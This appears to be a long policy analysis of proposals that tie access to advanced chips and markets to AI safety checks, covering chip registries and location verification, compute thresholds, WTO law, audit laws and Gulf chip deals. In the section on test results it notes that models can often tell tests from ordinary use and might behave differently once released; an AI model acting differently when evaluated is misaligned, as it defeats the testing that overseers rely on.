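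*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, check compliance and promote access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The proposal is modelled on the link between nuclear trade and inspections. Unlike Trager's organisation, the agency would look at individual companies and data centres, and perhaps eventually send inspectors into the largest ones, though Belfield regards this as a difference of degree.

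The Secure Chips Agreement could start with just the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips made, so ordinary electronics would be unaffected. Developers have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive, so suppliers would have new chips to withhold every year.

The suppliers would build the system in four stages. They would first register advanced chips, then trace each one from owner to owner, then add security features to the hardware, and finally refuse chips to countries outside the safety regime. A government that joined early would therefore accept a good deal of tracking before access to chips depended on joining the regime.

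Two of Belfield's assumptions are out of date. The paper cites assessments that chip smuggling was relatively small, but Epoch AI's later estimates contradict them. It also describes the existing controls as a complete cut-off, and argues that the agreement would be less hostile to China because it would offer a way to regain access. The US has since allowed some Chinese companies to buy H200s without any certificate, so the offer is now worth having only if it covers something better than what China can already get.

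### Treaties that limit development itself

The remaining two proposals focus on stopping dangerous development and use trade to support that aim. The conditional AI safety treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would set a computing threshold above which developers face audits of the model, the company's information security and how the company is run. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged from the findings that the risks were unacceptable. In return, each government would mainly get the assurance that its rivals' developers face the same audits and might have to stop too.

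*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published in November 2025, would impose the pause from the start. Aaron Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superhuman AI as a probable cause of human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the rules impossible to verify. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and keep it where monitors could check its use.

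Members could still use existing AI applications that the coalition considered safe, and run permitted work on supervised chips. The coalition would deny chips to countries that stayed out, and the draft agreement allows stronger action against a project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

| Proposal | Who must join first | Main duty | Benefit | Who decides compliance | China, if others start without it |
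|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A group with large markets | Regulate civilian AI to a common standard | Trade in AI products and inputs, and help with monitoring | An international organisation, though members apply the trade limits | Loses sales to members until it is certified |
| O'Keefe | The United States and allies in the chip supply chain | Regulate advanced AI and help control its spread | A share in safe AI | Not settled in detail | Presumably faces coordinated controls |
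| Belfield | The five main chip-supplying economies | Meet the agency's standards and track chips | Large quantities of advanced chips | An international agency | Stays under chip controls, with a way in if it can prove compliance |
| Scholefield and colleagues | The United States and China | Accept audits and possible pauses | Mainly assurance about rivals | A network of safety institutes | The treaty fails in its purpose |
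| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Stop the largest training runs and some research | Supervised computing and safe applications | The coalition's own monitors | The ban fails unless members can stop Chinese projects |

#### Which of these are packages for everyone?

O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans would give a country like C a real benefit in return for accepting regulation, because suppliers could otherwise refuse to sell it the technology. But the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia already buy in bulk, and Belfield expects them to resent a new condition on their imports.

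Trager's plan mainly excludes outsiders. A country that now sells AI products freely would accept the standard to keep doing so, so the plan threatens it with a loss, as in the four-party example, rather than offering it a benefit. The founding members would gain more, because their companies would face one set of rules instead of many and would no longer compete with untested products.

None of the plans led by American allies currently looks like a good bargain for China. Beijing has been restricting imports of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy, so a promise of slightly better chips may not persuade it. A founding group without China would also write standards that China would have to accept in full if it joined later. China could respond by certifying countries through its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Countries with Chinese certification could then try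 to trade with both sides, which would weaken the threat of exclusion for everyone.

The other two treaties avoid this problem by requiring China to join from the start, but they place much heavier demands on the leading developers. OpenAI and Google would get little from supervised access to applications they already own. Under the MIRI draft, they would lose the right to build their next models, and Nvidia would lose its best customers. Governments could impose this by law without the companies' signatures, but the companies would have strong reasons to fight ratification, and no commercial benefit in the draft comes close to compensating them. The draft makes sense only for governments that fear superintelligence more than they want the income from it.

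### What must outsiders be able to check?

A supplier can make access to chips depend only on conditions it can observe at least some of the time. The three most important are where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for a very large training run, and what tests of the resulting model showed.

#### Chip location

Belfield thinks a registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have a unique ID number, the registry would record each sale, and auditors would check random samples. If a chip disappeared, the last registered owner would have to explain. A registry of new chips would not show where smugglers had taken older ones, and it would miss chips that China makes for itself.

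A chip could also help to prove its location. A trusted computer sends it a coded question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres and the chip must be less than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. The method also works only if nobody can copy the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply.

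Part of the technology for making chip access depend on safety checks is now available. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in, but customers would choose whether to install it. A safety agreement would need to make installation compulsory.

Some researchers want chips that stop working unless an outside party regularly renews their permission, which would let a supplier withdraw the benefit even after shipping the chips. Nvidia rejected such switches in 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. In July of that year, China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected tracking and shutdown features in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Features that make a chip safer to sell can thus put buyers off, and a supplier that insists on them may have to offer more of other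 benefits.

A registered location also does not show who is renting the chip, which is how Chinese companies got around the earlier export rules.

#### Large training runs

Most proposals use the amount of computing in a training run to decide which models need attention, since companies can count it before anyone knows what the model can do. Scholefield and colleagues found that thresholds in treaty proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Trager's threshold would have covered models trained with a twentieth as many.

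A rough calculation shows what monitors would have to find. An H100 in a well-run training cluster performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. A run of 10²⁴ then needs

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 billion chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would finish in a month, which is why Trager's plan licenses data centres of that size. Sixteen chips would need five years to reach 10²⁴ but only about 18 days to reach 10²², the point at which MIRI's supervision starts. Lower thresholds catch more dangerous work, but monitors have to watch far more buildings.

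The biggest data centres are easy to find because they use as much electricity as a city, but it is harder to tell what they are being used for. Researchers have proposed that chips keep tamper-resistant records, which an auditor could compare with the developer's account of a training run, or that auditors send tasks to randomly chosen chips to see whether they are free. Either method could reveal an undeclared run without exposing the model. Both are still mostly at the research stage, and no agreement yet lets the United States or China use them in the other's data centres. Until one does, a supplier would have to rely on electricity use, purchase records, cloud companies' reports and intelligence.

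The threshold also needs constant revision, because better methods let developers build the same model with less computing. One proposal in the review by Scholefield and colleagues would have governments meet at least yearly to adjust it, and another suggests a review every couple of months. After the main training run, a developer can also make a model much more capable with extra training or by giving it longer to work on each problem, and experts disagree about whether to count this computing toward the threshold. A country could pass every check on training runs and still have a model that later becomes dangerous.

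#### Test results

Outsiders can confirm that a model was tested much more easily than they can confirm that it is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify that a model is safe. Small changes in how testers word a question can alter the result, and no one can list every way a model might cause harm.

A bad test result is ambiguous too. Luca Righetti, an AI researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that can answer hard biology questions might still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He thinks a model that can't answer them is probably safe in that respect. But this holds only if the testers got the model to do its best. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use. A model might therefore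 behave differently once it is released.

For this reason, making access to chips depend on a model "passing" would be risky. A supplier could instead require that a competent tester had enough time and access, that the developer submitted the model it later released, and that the regulator received the full results. Trager's and Belfield's plans could start with such conditions, because the plans mainly involve certifying that a country has a working system. The conditional treaty needs more, since someone must decide when a risk is unacceptable and order a pause. If American and Chinese institutes disagreed about the same result, the testing method could not settle the disagreement.

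### Would the trade limits break WTO rules?

On their face, such conditions conflict with world trade rules. The main treaty on trade in goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), requires a member that gives an advantage to one country's products to extend it "immediately and unconditionally" to similar products from all other members, and this covers exports as well as imports. Another article forbids most import and export bans, including those that work through licences. A WTO member that sells chips to certified countries but refuses them to an uncertified member probably breaks both rules. A hosted model fits better as a service, and the separate agreement on services also requires equal treatment of foreign suppliers, with some exemptions.

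The question is then whether an exception applies. Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that their limits could probably be justified, but they are defending their own proposal and skip some difficulties.

#### The exception for life and health

Article XX of the GATT permits measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". WTO judges weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade, then ask whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Preventing an AI catastrophe would easily count as important. A state would find it harder to show that refusing an entire country's AI products protects people better than testing each product at the border would.

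The measure must also avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, a test that a similar scheme failed. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In *US – Shrimp* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how the United States had applied it. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as its own, negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when they were caught with turtle-safe nets.

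Certifying jurisdictions has this last weakness, since a developer in an uncertified country might pass every test and still be shut out. The Appellate Body approved the revised US shrimp rules in 2001, after the United States agreed to accept foreign programmes that worked as well as its own, allowed in individual shipments caught with the right nets and made a real effort to negotiate a treaty. An AI coalition could copy these changes by recognising different national systems that achieve the same results, letting individual developers prove compliance and inviting China to negotiate before excluding it.

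Coalition members would also have to apply the rules to their own developers. In *US – Gambling* (2005), the United States could defend its ban on internet betting as necessary to protect public morals, but it lost on one point because its law seemed to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. Similarly, a country that let its own developers skip safety tests could not easily bar untested foreign models.

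Trager and colleagues expect an international standard to help the coalition defend its trade measures, because the WTO's agreement on technical rules favours measures based on one. But the Appellate Body held in *US – Tuna II* (2012) that a body setting such standards must be open to every WTO member. It refused to recognise a dolphin-protection agreement as such a body because countries could join only by invitation. Starting with a small club of allies that excluded China would be the quickest way to form the coalition, but it would weaken the coalition's legal defence for the same reason.

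Similar reasoning applies if the benefit is a tariff cut. In *EC – Tariff Preferences* (2004), the EU lost a case about extra tariff cuts it gave 12 countries for fighting the drug trade, because the list was closed and had no clear criteria for joining. The Appellate Body allowed rich countries to treat developing countries differently when their needs differed, as long as countries with similar needs got the same terms. A tariff cut for developing countries that test AI would need published criteria and would have to be open to every developing country that met them.

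#### The security exception

GATT's Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The United States has long argued that this leaves the decision entirely to the government concerned. But the article lists three situations in which the exception applies, covering nuclear materials, arms and supplies for the military, and measures taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

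In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel decided that judges may check whether one of these situations exists. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency. In 2022, panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding that a worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency in international relations.

The WTO's national security exception is easier to justify for chip controls than for steel tariffs. A government could argue that an advanced chip indirectly supplies a foreign military, or that tension with China is serious enough to be an emergency. When China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, Washington replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. It would be harder to use the exception against Brazil or Indonesia if the only concern was a weak AI regulator.

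Bargaining could also weaken the security argument. If A says that selling chips to B threatens its essential security, and then offers to sell them in return for testing and a lower tariff on soybeans, a panel might doubt that the threat was the real reason for the limit. A could answer that the testing removes the danger, but it would be difficult to justify the tariff demand on security grounds. A package is easier to defend if its safety duties reduce the risk that the trade limit is supposed to address.

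A separate clause covers action members take to meet their UN Charter duties to keep international peace. A Security Council resolution could therefore protect the trade limits, but China could veto it.

#### How much would a ruling matter?

A government that loses before a WTO panel can appeal, but the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. The United States appealed the steel rulings, so those rulings have no legal force. The greater danger for a coalition may be that China or another excluded country retaliates without waiting for a ruling.

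The coalition could instead ask the WTO for a waiver like the one it granted for the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003 to keep rebel groups from selling diamonds to pay for wars. Kimberley members certify that each shipment of rough diamonds is free of these conflict diamonds, and they may trade rough diamonds only with other members. The WTO waiver, granted in May 2003 and since extended, protects these trade limits from legal challenge. WTO rules require three-quarters of members to support a waiver, though in practice members decide by consensus. Governments agreed about conflict diamonds fairly easily, since the scheme was open to any country willing to meet its terms and no major power depended on the banned trade. A waiver for AI would be much harder to get if China saw the scheme as a way to keep it from buying chips.

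## What do AI companies receive for testing and reporting?

Every scheme that ties chips or market access to safety checks assumes that developers will hand over their models for testing. A government can require this by law, but a firm that gets nothing in return has reasons to lobby against the law, do as little as it allows, or keep its product out of the country. In 2024, Meta withheld a new version of its Llama models from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation. In the four-party example, firm F loses 2 points from the safety duty and signs only because it gains 3 from selling abroad.

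Governments can offer a firm more than foreign sales. They can agree to accept a single test in several countries, which saves fees and time. They can offer legal certainty by saying in advance what satisfies the law. They can also keep test results confidential, which protects trade secrets.

Protection from lawsuits could be worth more. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance each year that it will owe $2 billion in damages for harm caused by its model. Its expected damages are $20 million a year, so a $5 million audit would pay for itself if it earned the developer legal protection that cut them by a quarter. Full immunity would be worth the whole $20 million, but it would remove much of the developer's financial reason to prevent the harm.

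Government contracts already reward security testing in cloud computing, a related field. Cloud companies must pass a security assessment under a programme called FedRAMP before they can handle US federal agencies' data, and other agencies can then reuse the result. The same incentive would have less effect on an AI developer that earns little from government.

### What do firms get under current arrangements?

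Most of the arrangements that developers have joined so far give them no benefit that depends on the safety duty.

| Arrangement | What the firm does | Benefit that depends on it | If the firm refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government testing agreements | Lets officials test models, including before release | None announced | No stated penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Sets up internal controls, an outside audit and board oversight | None | No penalty |
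| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Discloses known risks and supports outside evaluation "where appropriate" | None yet | No penalty |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing compulsory, but it may choose an audit | A court may take the audit into account | Loses that possible help in court |
| EU Code of Practice | Assesses risks, reports incidents and usually admits outside evaluators | A recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act | Must show compliance another way |
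| Anthropic's commitments, June 2026 | Looks for security risks and reports malicious activity | Permission to serve foreign users | Controls could return |

The last of these, which ended the June suspension of Anthropic's models, most clearly bundles safety obligations with a commercial benefit, but the benefit was only the return of customers the company had before the suspension.

#### The American testing agreements

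The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for national security risks. It reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

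Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, pointed out that the government had not published the original agreements. Its announcement did not define a serious finding or specify what would happen if a developer ignored one. Under an earlier voluntary pledge to Britain's institute, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had provided models before release by June 2024, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had.

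A developer may still gain from free expert testing and a better relationship with officials, but that relationship offers limited protection. Anthropic had been working with the centre for almost two years when the government ordered the company to cut off foreign users in June 2026.

That month President Trump also signed an order creating a wider scheme that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says Trump delayed signing that draft after industry objected. The shorter review is less of a burden, but it gives firms no reason to take part. Participation is voluntary, as Newsday (2026) reports, so a developer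 that stays out can release its model up to a month sooner.

Testers also need enough skill to find problems and enough authority for their findings to matter. Haven noted in 2024 that leading AI researchers could earn nearly $1 million a year in private companies, far more than government agencies usually pay. Under a voluntary agreement, testers cannot stop a release themselves. The Commerce Department can restrict a model through export controls, as it did with Anthropic's, but such restrictions might make other developers more cautious about what they show the department's testers.

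The new scheme is also hard for outsiders to judge. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent in September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework behind the scheme. Secrecy may suit the developers, but a foreign government can hardly accept an American test in place of its own without knowing what the test involves.

#### The White House accord and the Paris Declaration

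On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its main terms. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of its board oversee the process.

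The accord creates no legal requirement, penalty, supervising agency or government certificate, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and the accord does not penalise Microsoft for staying out.

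The signatories did not get legal certainty in return either. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a broadly favourable assessment from the libertarian Cato Institute, criticises the accord for not specifying when or on what grounds the government may intervene. Anthropic most wanted to know this after the June suspension. Signing might add a legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly promised an audit and did not carry it out.

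Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets no common testing method, so one company could commission a thorough examination and another a brief paperwork review, and both could say they had kept their word.

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November. It commits developers to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The governments recognise a need for clear liability rules that would give companies legal certainty. According to the declaration, "clear incentives can be used" to encourage safety, but it does not name any incentive or make one depend on a test.

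Companies continue to sign such documents. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that agreed to another ten principles in December 2026. They may hope to improve their reputations or influence later laws. These benefits are real, but a company can get them as soon as it signs and may keep them for some time even if it neglects the testing.

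#### California's two audit laws

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating the people who audit AI companies. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, prohibits anyone not on it from selling audits that check compliance with state law. SB 813 lets the state designate the more expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom has since ordered officials to publish the criteria for this designation by May 2027, eight months before the legal deadline.

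Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. The possible reward is in SB 813's final clause, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was carried out to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's lawyers think a court might count the audit in the developer's favour, but say the meaning is unclear. The clause does not say which side the audit should help, and if an auditor had warned of a fault that the developer never fixed, the victim's lawyers might use the report against the developer. An earlier version of the bill seems to have offered more, as LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a certification that might have protected developers from liability.

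The developer can choose and pay its auditor, so it might look for the most lenient one. Under SB 813, an independent verification organization may not accept a fee that depends on its findings. But an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law prohibits this only while the audit is under way.

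The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws, while OpenAI supported them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the alliance's argument that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection. It directs officials to accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere, where practicable and if the audits meet California's criteria. In principle, a developer could use one audit in both California and another jurisdiction.

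#### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers the clearest legal benefit to developers that aren't already in trouble with a regulator. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Code, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to do this. Until official technical standards are ready, developers that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign must show the European Commission that they comply in some other way.

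The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules on these models. It must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the fine. It has also said that it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code, while other developers may receive more requests for information. Signatories still lack complete certainty, because only the official standards will create a formal presumption that a developer has complied.

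Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainties and went further than the Act. Meta can still sell in Europe, but it lost the simpler way of proving that it complies with the Act.

The Code normally requires independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, but it exempts a developer that has looked for qualified ones and found none. If evaluators remain scarce, developers could use this exemption often. The Act itself does not require outside evaluation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws. New York removed a requirement for outside evaluation from its AI safety law after fierce opposition, and California added one to a 2025 law and then took it out, but Illinois kept its requirement.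 Developers would probably need something in return for this duty more than for any other a treaty might contain.

### Would firms accept federal testing in exchange for fewer state laws?

Congress is considering a larger benefit for American developers: relief from state AI laws through a federal law that would override, or preempt, them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that would have required little of developers in return. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft with a clearer exchange. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly audits of the leading developers.

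A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the freeze to get state protections struck down in court.

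Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, but states could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The quoted phrase does not make clear whether audit requirements that states have already enacted, such as Illinois's, would survive.

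On 19 November 2026, Trahan released an outline that would change the exchange again. Under her "floor preemption", state laws more protective than the federal law would stand, and the federal law would override weaker ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). She has not published the full text. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

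The industry argues that complying with fifty sets of rules costs more than complying with one. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that states might define AI products differently and that small companies would be least able to afford the differences. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult. His association estimates that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that depends on the association's assumption of faster AI adoption.

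Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and that their experiments could show federal lawmakers what works. He accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but thinks a freeze could stop states from responding to new dangers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. He thinks a strong enough federal law would provide a common standard without a broad ban on state rules.

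Trahan's change removes much of what developers hoped to gain. If California keeps a stricter audit rule, a developer that sells there must meet both that rule and the federal one. The developer might save some work in states with weaker laws, but those laws were already the least burdensome. Developers could reasonably ask for something else in return for the federal audits.

Preemption is also a poor way to make any one firm comply. A ban on state rules would benefit developers that skipped their federal audits as well as those that completed them, and Congress could hardly restore California's law for one company. Fines or other federal penalties would have to deter developers from skipping audits. A uniform national law could still help with a treaty. If the federal government promised to accept Japanese tests but Illinois still required its own, a Japanese developer would get less than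 the treaty seemed to offer.

### How much could one shared test save?

Mutual recognition could give developers a benefit that does depend on testing. In a hypothetical example, markets X, Y and Z each require their own safety test before a model goes on sale. Each test costs $2 million and takes six weeks. The developer's safety team can support only one test at a time, so the model reaches X after six weeks, Y after 12 and Z after 18. Each week of delay in one market costs the developer $5 million in profit.

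The three governments then agree on one shared test. It is more thorough, so it costs $3 million and takes eight weeks, and each government needs another week to read the results.

| | Three separate tests | One shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before sale in X, Y and Z | 6, 12 and 18 | 9, 9 and 9 |
| Profit lost to delay | $180 million | $135 million |
| Fees | $6 million | $3 million |
| Total cost | $186 million | $138 million |

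The developer saves $48 million, nearly all of it from reaching Y and Z sooner. Customers in X wait three weeks longer. If Z refuses to recognise the shared test and runs its own afterwards, the model goes on sale there after 14 weeks and the total rises to $165 million, which removes more than half of the saving.

The benefit also disappears if the developer has enough staff to run all three separate tests at once. The developer could then sell everywhere after six weeks at a total cost of $96 million, which is $42 million less than under the shared test. A large company might therefore prefer the old system unless the governments made the shared test quicker.

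The shared test would save a small developer more relative to its profit. If delay costs it only $100,000 a week in each market, three tests in sequence would cost it $9.6 million and the shared test $5.7 million. That $3.9 million saving equals 13 weeks of its profit from all three markets, while the large developer's $48 million saving equals about three weeks. Even if the small developer could run the separate tests at once, they would cost it $7.8 million, so it would still prefer the shared test.

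This partly answers the objection that safety rules protect large companies from smaller rivals. A newcomer can afford one shared test more easily than three, but the $3 million fee alone still equals ten weeks of the small developer's profit. Governments could exempt models below a computing threshold, as the FRONTIER Act would, or base fees on revenue.

The example assumes that all three markets require a test by law. If testing is voluntary, as it is for most purposes in the United States, a shared certificate saves a developer nothing, because the developer can already sell without one. Governments would have to require testing before they could offer developers relief from repeating it.

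### What must governments trust in each other's evaluators?

Z's government has to trust that an evaluator in X is competent, has tested the same model that will go on sale, and will report a bad result even about X's most valuable company. It also has to trust that the evaluator can keep secrets, because someone who stole the model or its test results could learn how to misuse the model. These questions are narrower than whether to certify a whole country's regulation, but they can still take years to settle.

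In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to work towards relying on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but little happened for almost two decades. Under a revised agreement in 2017, American officials assessed the inspectors of each EU country separately and approved the last of the 28 in July 2019. Each side kept the right to inspect a factory itself. AI evaluators are still working out what to measure, and don't have the decades of shared practice that drug inspectors could compare.

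When governments rely on one shared test, they also all miss any flaw that it misses. Suppose each of the three separate tests misses a particular dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and each government tells the others what it finds, all three miss the flaw only 0.8% of the time. A shared test that misses it 10% of the time is more reliable than any one of the separate tests but much less reliable than all three together. In practice, the three evaluators would probably use similar methods and make some of the same mistakes, so the gap between the shared test and the three separate ones would be smaller. Governments could reduce it further by retesting a random sample of models and suspending recognition of any evaluator that missed serious problems.

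They would also have to stop developers from choosing the easiest evaluator among the three countries. Europe had this problem with medical devices. A manufacturer could get a device certified in any member state and then sell it in all of them. In 2012, undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on one that had been withdrawn for harming patients, and found a certifier willing to approve it. The EU later tightened its rules for certifiers. Fewer qualified, and manufacturers complained of long waits.

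For AI, the governments could assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, so that evaluators could not win more business by being lenient. Developers could no longer choose their evaluator and might wait longer for an evaluation. They might also object to an evaluator from a country whose companies compete with them.

The Paris Declaration could be a first step towards this kind of recognition. Its signatories promise common technical standards and agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, which would let governments compare one another's work. But they do not promise to accept one another's tests. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI. Even if the nine signatory governments later recognised a shared test, an American developer could still face a separate one at home, and the nine would have no agreed way to judge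 a test carried out in China.

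## What have governments traded in AI deals since 2025?

The Paris Declaration mentions incentives without offering any, but in other AI deals since 2025, governments have given each other large ones in the form of chips, investment, tariff cuts and cash. None of the main deals is known to make these benefits conditional on testing models or reporting incidents. Several have other conditions, mostly meant to keep China from getting American chips.

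| Deal | What the United States gave | What the other side gave | Did either depend on a safety duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, 2025 | Licences for advanced chips | Investment and protection against diversion | Not in the published terms |
| Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Licences for advanced chips | Investment and protection against diversion | Not in the published terms |
| Chip sales to China, from August 2025 | Licences for older chips | A share of the revenue, paid by the American seller | No |
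| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | Cooperation on supply chains | Help in protecting technology and infrastructure | No |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Planned tariff cuts, AI talks and an incident channel | The same | No stated connection |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | A promise of joint guardrails | The same, by Trump's account | No benefit attached |

### Chips for investment in the Gulf

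In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy. President Trump visited the Gulf the same week. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus that could eventually use 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the United Arab Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

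In return, the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. They also promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion, where chips, or the use of them, reach someone the licence does not allow. Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States and later raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion. Nvidia agreed to sell an initial 18,000 of its GB300 chips to Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company.

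The investment seems to have been a real condition. The Commerce Department held back most of the Emirati licences for months, and the press reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emirates to settle their American investments first. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

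Those requirements are easy to confuse with a safety duty, but G42 could meet either without the other. If it guarded its data centre well, accounted for every chip and turned away every Chinese customer, it would keep every security promise that the two governments have described, even if it then trained a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon and released it untested. It could also meet the safety duty by having outside experts test the model thoroughly, and still lose its licences for renting a few thousand chips to a Chinese company through an intermediary.

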